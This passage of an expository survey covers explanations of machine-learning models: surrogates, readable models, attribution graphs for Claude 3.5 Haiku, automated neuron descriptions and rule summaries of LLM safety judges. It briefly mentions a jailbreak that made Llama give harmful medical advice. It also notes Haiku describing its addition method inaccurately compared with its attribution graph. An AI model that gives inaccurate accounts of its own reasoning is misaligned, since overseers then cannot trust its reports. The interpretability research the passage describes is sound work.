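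The first sum runs over the houses in the training data. The second penalizes the changes and pushes the less useful ones to zero, so there are fewer to remember. A larger λ makes the explanation simpler but less faithful. With k regions, the reader has at most kn factors to learn, and fewer if some changes are zero.

Bo and colleagues compared Incremental XAI with a single surrogate, separate surrogates for the same two regions, and LIME. The table shows how far, on average, each explanation's estimate was from the forest's prediction, in thousands of dollars.

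| Houses | Single surrogate | Separate regional surrogates | Base factors and changes | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.4 | 48.5 | 53.8 | 32.4 |
| Under 2,500 square feet | 54.3 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 26.9 |
| 2,500 square feet or more | 107.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 47.0 |

One split of the houses closed more than half the gap between the single surrogate and LIME. Adding the penalty on changes then reversed about a quarter of that improvement. The four methods ranked in the same order for models of heart disease and of cars' fuel efficiency.

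### What people retained

To find out which explanations people could learn, Bo and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 people recruited through Prolific. Another 336 failed the screening questions, which checked whether they could use the factors correctly. Each participant saw only one of the four kinds of explanation, and half took more than 90 minutes.

Participants worked through 30 houses, drawn from a set with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual ones. For each house, they:

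1. saw its features and estimated both the explanation's output and the forest's prediction;
2. saw the explanation and estimated the forest's prediction again;
3. saw the forest's actual prediction.

The first step was a simulation test that depended on memory, because the explanation was out of sight. At the end, participants tried to recall the factors for houses in general, for ordinary houses and for unusual ones. The paper reports most results as averages over several groups.

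| Participants estimated | Less accurate groups | Average error | More accurate groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest's prediction, explanation hidden | Single surrogate | $270,100 | The other three | $172,600 |
| Forest's prediction, explanation visible | Single surrogate | $145,100 | The other three | $66,000 |
| Explanation's output, explanation hidden | Single surrogate and LIME | $231,600 | Both regional groups | $134,200 |

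When the explanation was hidden, the people who had learned the single surrogate were the worst overall at predicting the forest's output. Those who had studied LIME explanations did about as well as the two regional groups, except on the unusual houses, where they did worse.

It is unclear how far the LIME group fell behind on unusual houses, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the regional groups were more accurate than the LIME group by $104,600, but it also gives $104,600 as the regional groups' average error. It gives a combined average error of $292,800 for the LIME and single-surrogate groups. If the difference is correct, the regional groups' average error was about $188,200. A difference of $104,600 would fit the paper's statement that the difference was 17.7% of the average house price, so the same figure for average error is probably a misprint. The combined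 average also overstates the LIME group's error, because the single-surrogate group made larger errors on these houses.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how accurately they recalled most factors. The exception was the *intercept*, the fixed amount that the explanation adds to or subtracts from every estimate. People with base factors and changes recalled it more accurately than the single-surrogate and LIME groups, by $456,000 on average, but not significantly more accurately than people with separate regional surrogates.

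The single surrogate's intercept was about −$1,040,000, so someone who remembered every other factor but forgot the intercept would be off by more than a million dollars. This may help explain why the people with the fewest factors to learn were also poor at predicting the explanation's output, although Bo and colleagues had expected them to be best.

The paper's summary claims more than these results show. It states that separate regional surrogates supported better recall and understanding than LIME, and that LIME users' understanding did not last once the explanations were hidden. But the regional surrogates' measured advantage in predicting the forest's output was limited to unusual houses, and their advantage in recall came mainly from one number.

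Presenting the regions as a base and changes saved time. With the explanation hidden, that group and the single-surrogate group took 47 seconds per house, while the other two groups took 56. But it didn't make predictions more accurate than separate regional surrogates did, and participants rated all four kinds of explanation about equally helpful.

Everyone saw the forest's prediction after each house, and no group worked without explanations, so some participants may have learned as much from the predictions as from the factors, especially for ordinary houses. Most of the remaining error seems to have come from the participants rather than from the explanations. On an equal mix of ordinary and unusual houses, the regional explanations would miss the forest's prediction by roughly $60,000 to $65,000, but participants who had learned them missed it by far more when they had to work from memory.

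### Other comparisons of local and global explanations

In Bo's experiment, every explanation used the same features and layout. Other comparisons are harder to interpret because their local and global explanations differed in ways besides how much of the model they covered.

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied a system that recommends computer-science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that most influenced the user's recommendations, and a local explanation listed two to four terms for one paper. In their first study, 15 researchers used each kind of explanation separately and another 15 used both together.

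Participants with both local and global explanations felt more confident that they could explain how the system should improve, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 participants mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, while only one mentioned not using the global explanation. Radensky and colleagues think the screen layout may have contributed to this.

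The second study, with 30 more researchers, included a small simulation test. Participants ranked three papers as they thought the system would. One was a relevant paper that the system had wrongly placed near the bottom. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect whether participants put that paper last. For one of two topics, people with only the global explanation finished faster than people with both kinds, but a follow-up study with time limits did not confirm any advantage. The participants were used to judging papers by their titles, so they may not have needed much explanation.

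In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) used small decision trees that predict heart disease. The local explanation described the path that led to one patient's result. The global explanation listed every rule for predicting high risk and pointed out the one that applied to the patient. The analysis covered 49 people, who each saw explanations for five patients.

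Participants rated the local and global explanations about equally understandable and complete, although they found the global ones wordier. After reading the global explanations, they made more mistakes in identifying which features had influenced the patient's result. They were wrong about 19% of features with the smaller tree and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7% and 13% after reading the local explanations.

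The scoring probably exaggerates this difference. For a local explanation, the right answer was the set of features on the patient's path, but for a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. Someone who read the global explanation correctly and picked only the features that affected the patient would therefore have got several wrong. Participants also rated their understanding of how the model would treat another patient, but they did not have to predict another patient's result.

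Eleven of the 49 participants strongly preferred local explanations, while the other 38 tended to rate global ones higher. Radensky and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohman and colleagues (2019) in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones, yet most of the laypeople in the heart-disease study tended to favor global ones. They also cite Dodge and colleagues (2019), who found that local explanations helped people judge the fairness of individual cases, as an applicant might need to, while people considered global explanations more useful for understanding the model, as an auditor might need to.

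### Models simple enough to read

A surrogate is necessary only if the model itself is too complex to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. A readable model is its own explanation, so it can't misrepresent what the model does, whereas an explanation added afterwards can be unreliable or misleading. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again, and the entire model is a short list:

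1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone with this list in front of them could answer every question in a simulation test. They could also see that the model treats young men differently from young women, which a local explanation of a 40-year-old's result might not show.

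The main objection is that a readable model may be less accurate. Rudin argued that the difference is often small when the data consist of meaningful features. Bo and colleagues also trained their simple models to predict the real outcomes instead of the forest's outputs, and their results give one example on each side. With two regions, the simple model missed actual house prices by $138,100 on average, compared with $132,500 for the forest. A company that replaced the forest with the simple model would add $5,600 to the average error, but would no longer need an explanation that differs from the forest's predictions by $48,500. For heart disease, however, the simple model was right 71.5% of the time and the forest 85.4%. These simple models had only two regions and four features, so a more accurate readable model might exist.

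A readable type of model can also grow too large to read. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) gives the example of a decision tree with a hundred levels. Sivaprasad and colleagues first built a tree with 19 leaves from their heart-disease data. For the experiment they used trees with only 6 to 10 leaves, and people still made more mistakes with the larger ones. Rudin's approach avoids unfaithful explanations, but it works only where a small model is accurate enough.

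### Naming the features that matter most

One way to shorten a global explanation is to name only the features that largely determine the output. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the *relevance* of a set of features S as

P(f(x) = f(z)), where x and z are random inputs with the same values for the features in S.

A *global probabilistic explanation* is the set with the highest relevance among those within a size limit. The local version uses the same formula but fixes x to the input being explained. The table shows both for the bank that rejects only self-employed applicants from the countryside.

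| Features in S | Relevance over all applicants | Relevance for a self-employed city applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 90% |
| Place | 84% | 100% |
| Employment status | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The bank approves 90% of applicants, so two random applicants get the same decision 82% of the time. Where people live has a relevance of 84%, only slightly above that baseline, so knowing it hardly helps. If the explanation can include only one feature, employment status is the better choice.

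Adding a feature never lowers the relevance over all applicants, but it can for the single applicant, because knowing only that someone is self-employed makes their approval less certain. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this difference makes certain global explanations much easier to compute than local ones.

Suppose someone wants a set of features with a relevance of at least 85% that stops meeting this target if any features are removed. For a global explanation, a computer can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, putting it back if the relevance falls below 85%. Once no single feature can be removed, no group can be either, because removing more features cannot raise the relevance.

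This shortcut fails for local explanations. For the self-employed city applicant, employment status alone reaches only 50%, which misses the target, while the empty set reaches 90%, which meets it. So a computer can't rule out smaller sets because a larger one fails, and it may have to check an enormous number of them. Finding such a local explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which means no known method is fast in every case. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global task is feasible for decision trees, and for any model if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

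The shortcut may not find the smallest possible set. Bassan and colleagues prove that a fast method can get within a constant factor of the smallest size for global explanations based on a fixed dataset, but that no fast method can guarantee this for local explanations, even under simple assumptions.

Koriche and Bounia consider all possible inputs instead of a fixed dataset, which usually contains only a tiny fraction of them. If the features are independent and each has a limited number of values, their method finds a set of features whose relevance is close to the best possible, even if it can only query the model and observe its outputs. The running time increases moderately with the number of features in the model but very steeply with the number allowed in the explanation.

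Koriche and Bounia compared their method with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. Like the linear model tree, the greedy method has nothing to guide it in the odd-number model. In tests with several models of this kind, their method found the best set in all 130 runs. The greedy method found it in 7 of the 120 runs that involved more than one relevant feature.

The difference was smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features. The new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. When the greedy method did not find the best set, it lost at most 0.018 in relevance. The greedy method took less than a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for five-feature explanations on the datasets whose times are in the paper's main text. With about 60 features, the new method takes several hours.

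The theoretical guarantee was also loose in these tests. It allowed relevance to be 0.35 below the best possible value, although relevance for a model with two outputs can only range from 0.5 to 1. The results were far better than the guarantee required, but the guarantee alone would be little help in judging whether an explanation is good.

For a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the best three-feature explanation used whether the person was over 31, was under 25 and had more than two earlier offences. Its relevance was 86%. These features divide people into eight groups, but two are empty because nobody is both over 31 and under 25. The calculation still includes these two groups because it assumes the features are independent.

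The explanation also doesn't state what the network predicts for each group, so a reader has to learn six outcomes as well as the three questions. Five yes/no questions would produce up to 32 groups. Koriche and Bounia limit the number of features partly because people can relate only so many variables at once, but they didn't test whether people could use the explanations.

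## Explaining language models one prompt at a time

A language model's input can be any text, rather than a short list of features like the income and place in the bank example. The model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. LIME can identify the words in a prompt that influenced the next token, but not what the model did with them. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps in between, for one prompt and one token at a time.

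### Attribution graphs

These steps are hard to read from the model itself because many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a *replacement model*, which swaps the neurons for a much larger number of *internal features*. Only a few of these features are active on any token, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million internal features.

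The replacement model is a surrogate, and not a very faithful one. In tests on a smaller language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half the prompts. The researchers therefore patch it for each prompt they want to explain:

1. They run the prompt and record which internal features are active. In Haiku's largest replacement, this was 235 per token on average.
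2. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the replacement gets wrong on this prompt. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between tokens. The patched replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one and the output. The result is an *attribution graph*, a network of nodes joined by these influences.
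4. They prune the graph by removing nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

In step 3, the influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. As with SHAP values, the sum is exact only for the input being explained.

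Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The table shows the effect of pruning one graph more and more heavily. Completeness measures how much of the input to the most important nodes the graph still accounts for.

| Nodes left | Completeness |
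|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The smallest version still has far more nodes than people can hold in working memory, and it leaves out more than 40% of the input. Grouping reduces the number of nodes further. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit, much as a reader treats FBI as one chunk.

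Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They say that grouping by hand is labour-intensive and likely to lose information.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

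In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement rather than Haiku, the researchers tested it by changing the activity of these features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with the California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

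This is good evidence that the Texas step affects Haiku's answer to this prompt. The swap also shows that features found with one prompt can have the same function in another. But it doesn't show that Haiku takes the same two steps for a little-known town or for a differently worded question. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it.

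Their other examples show how hard it is to guess how far a mechanism extends. The researchers found features for possible rhymes active before Haiku started the second line of a rhyming couplet, but in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the words.

A mechanism can also apply to a much wider range of inputs than its graph suggests. For 36 + 59, one important feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature is active in some academic citations, where Haiku predicts the year of publication. Volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959 appeared in 1995, so the year ends in 5 for the same reason that the sum does. Nobody could have predicted this from the graph for 36 + 59. Unlike an anchor, an attribution graph doesn't specify which inputs it applies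 to.

### Hours of work for one token

Computing a graph is quick, but understanding it takes much longer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports computation times from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

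Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" per prompt means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying explanation takes an average of 12 hours. Studying 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years, while 10,000 explanations that take 30 seconds each would take two working weeks. Each graph also covers only one token, and a 300-word reply contains about 400 tokens.

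Some of the failures have known causes. The method copies the attention pattern without explaining it, so it misses any step that depends on where the model attends. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how Haiku identified that option, 1945, as correct. When the prompt was a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

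The published examples are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A reader relying on these examples would learn mainly about the behaviour of Haiku that the method can reveal.

The estimates date from March 2025. Researchers from five organisations have since collaborated to replicate and extend the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs. But people still do much of the interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts work out the final account from the graph for each prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of labelling groups.

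A computer can also read the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. A person could use such a system to find mistakes without studying the graphs, though a warning that a step is probably wrong doesn't explain how the model works.

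### Connections that hold for every prompt

The replacement model also has weights that don't depend on the prompt. In principle, someone could read these weights once instead of studying thousands of graphs. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections hard to understand.

The main problem is *interference*. Because so many features share the same channels, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. These connections don't affect the model's behaviour, but they look as important as those that do. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games.

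They got a more readable list by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = V · E[a(s)·a(t)] / E[a(t)]

Here V is the original weight between features s and t, and E is an average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, which removes the interference. But the adjustment also removes some important connections from the list, such as when s always prevents t from becoming active, because then the two are never active together.

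The weights also leave out influences that pass through attention, which vary from prompt to prompt. This is another reason a list of weights can't replace the graphs.

The researchers had more success when they narrowed the range of prompts. They took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of those sums. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5. This regional explanation worked partly because the researchers could check each feature on every sum in the region. It was still large, with 2,931 prominent features in the smaller of the two models they studied.

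Graphs of different prompts are also hard to combine, because different features may play the same role. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A computer that matched graphs feature by feature would therefore miss much of what the prompts have in common.

### Descriptions written by machines

Someone also has to work out what each feature or neuron does, usually by studying texts in which it is active. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to automate this, and many later systems use versions of it. One language model, the explainer, is given texts marked with a neuron's activity and writes a description. A second, the simulator, predicts the activity from the description and the unmarked texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual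 values.

The table shows an invented example with two candidate descriptions.

| | We | lost | the | match | and | wept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "defeat or grief" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Predicted from "sport" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

This is a simulation test for one small part of the model, with a language model in place of the person. It makes a bad description easy to reject if the texts include cases where the description is wrong.

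A description of a neuron based only on the words near where it activates can miss what the neuron depends on. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 128 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the activity depended increasingly on text further back.

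### Combining graphs over many prompts

ADAG, the system in that paper, uses this kind of information to group neurons across prompts. It starts with an attribution graph for each prompt, in which the nodes are neurons instead of internal features. For each neuron, it records how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each of the five most likely next tokens.

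ADAG then calculates how similar two neurons are on a prompt, using

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the similarity of what activates them and b is the similarity of their effects. Negative values count as zero. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then b is zero and so is the result, however large a is. This keeps neurons with opposite effects apart, so that they don't cancel out as the effects of self-employment did in the bank's average.

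ADAG averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the researcher chooses. Language models write two descriptions of each group, one of what activates it and one of its effects. ADAG generates several candidates for each description and keeps the one with the highest simulator score. Another language model then rewrites the two descriptions as a summary for people to read.

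Arora and colleagues tested the grouping on questions about state capitals like the one about Dallas. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups weren't clearly separate. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight and distinct groups, ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

They also compared machine-written descriptions of eight groups with human ones. The average scores were almost the same for describing what activates a group (0.77 for the machine and 0.78 for people), but the machine scored higher for describing the group's effects (0.81 versus 0.65). These results look like progress, because Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that human labels were generally more reliable than those from their own automated system.

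The comparison may favour the machine, however, because ADAG chooses its descriptions by the same score that the comparison uses. As the paper describes it, the explainer and the simulator also work from the same prompts, so a high score doesn't show that a description holds for new prompts. The score covers the two descriptions but not the final summary, where the last language model could introduce a mistake.

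Averaging over prompts also loses information. If two neurons act alike on half the prompts and differently on the rest, their average similarity is middling, and a reader can't tell from it on which prompts they act alike. If two neurons appear together on only one prompt, their similarity is based on that prompt alone.

Arora and colleagues report that ADAG recovered readable accounts of tasks that people had already analysed. They also used it to find groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that made Llama give harmful medical advice. Changing these groups' activity altered the model's behaviour. The second result is more relevant to a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

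### Rules for a language model used as a judge

Researchers can also summarise a language model's decisions without looking inside it. Companies use some language models as judges, for example to decide whether a user's request is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduced GloVE, which merges local explanations of a judge's decisions into general rules.

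In one of their examples, a judge wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The local explanation is

harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry

To explain the judge's decision, a separate language model suggests reasons for and against it. LIME finds the words that most influenced the judge, such as "cut off". Another language model then discards any reason that these words don't support.

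GloVE collects the reasons from many such explanations and repeatedly merges similar ones. A language model proposes several labels for each cluster of reasons, and a program called FactReasoner estimates whether each reason implies each label. GloVE picks the label implied by the most reasons and merges only those reasons. For example, "cutting off heads" and "stabbing" might both become "violence".

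GloVE requires a reason to imply its label with a set probability, t. This prevents labels that don't fit, but it also favours vague ones, because almost anything implies a label like "sensitive content". The formal guarantee also weakens with each round of merging, because it contains the factor tᴺ, where N is the number of rounds. If t is 0.9, this factor falls to 0.35 after ten rounds.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from important words. The table shows how often each summary agreed with two judges, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard.

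| Test set | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

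GloVE did better than GELPE for Granite Guardian, except on BeaverTails, where they tied. For LlamaGuard, GELPE agreed with the judge more often on five of the seven datasets. However, GELPE got some of this agreement by giving the more common answer. On XSTest, its F1 score, which penalises this, was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE.

GloVE's highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the weakest evidence of how well it captures a judge's reasoning. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a summary that called everything harmful would nearly always agree with a good judge. GloVE did much worse on XSTest, which also includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

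Gajcin and colleagues also tested GloVE on rewritten texts, and they count it in GloVE's favour that its accuracy changed little. But an explanation of a model should change when the model's behaviour does. After the researchers added irrelevant passages to texts from OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while that of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The two had been about equally accurate on the original texts, so they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the rewritten ones, which made the rules a worse description of Granite Guardian even though they were more accurate.

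The researchers then gave 18 colleagues a simulation test. Half saw GloVE's rules and half saw GELPE's, and each person predicted the judge's decision on ten requests from XSTest. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, not a significant difference. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. GloVE's users rated its explanations as more useful (p = 0.04), but the researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand them.

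Limited fidelity may explain some of these mistakes. Even someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would match Granite Guardian on 74% of XSTest requests and LlamaGuard on only 60%.

The form of the rules may also have confused people. When GloVE makes predictions with a rule such as "harmful if the user asks how to make a weapon, despite a video-game context", it applies the rule only to texts that contain both the request and at least one of the "despite" conditions. Most readers would instead take the rule to mean that the judge rejects all such requests, even those about games.

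### Checking a machine's summary

People can read a few pages of rules or descriptions much faster than thousands of graphs, but they have to decide whether to believe what they read. Mistakes can be hard to notice in clear, plausible text.

For example, when the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its written answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A reader with only this answer would have had no reason to doubt it, because schools teach addition this way and the method gives the right sum. The attribution graph instead shows one path that estimates the sum is near 92 and another that works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95.

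Experts make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 often came next in the texts they had looked at. Plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums let them correct such mistakes.

The wrong label would score well on a careless test. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If the feature is on for those 200 and off for the rest, the wrong label is still correct for about 92% of the sums. The correlation between the label's predictions and the feature's activity is more revealing, at 0.43. If the test used only sums that activate the feature and texts without arithmetic, the wrong label would get a perfect score.

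The best way to catch fluent mistakes is therefore to test a summary on new inputs, including some where a rival description predicts a different result. For this feature, 27 + 18 is enough, because the sum ends in 5 but the feature should stay off.

A second kind of test changes features inside the model, as the researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. It can show that a description fits the model's internal computation as well as its output. These tests are fairly coarse, since they usually change a whole group of features and check only the direction of the effect. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the replacement model's predictions about such changes became much less accurate over many layers.

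Automatic checks can catch some mistakes before anyone reads the summary. When Gajcin and colleagues removed the FactReasoner check, the rules' agreement with Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests. They state that agreement with Granite Guardian fell on every test set, but it rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench. For LlamaGuard, the check helped on only some test sets.

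The checker can also miss the same things as the summariser if both are language models. In GloVE, a different model from the judge suggests the reasons, so a reason can fit the influential words and sound convincing but have nothing to do with the judge's decision. Gajcin and colleagues write that their method verifies that the reasons are enough to change the outcome, but the procedure they describe checks only whether the influential words support the reasons.

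A simulator may predict well from its own knowledge, just as the language models guessed a classifier's outputs from the names of its classes. Testing the simulator without the description would show how much the description adds.

Readers can also test a summary themselves by using it to predict the model's output for new prompts. This takes seconds per prompt instead of hours, and it also tests their understanding. If thirty predictions in a row are correct, readers can be 95% confident that the error rate on prompts of that kind is no higher than about 10%. Finding rarer errors takes thousands of predictions, which is practical only for a computer. Some errors will remain because no short summary of a complex model can be completely faithful.
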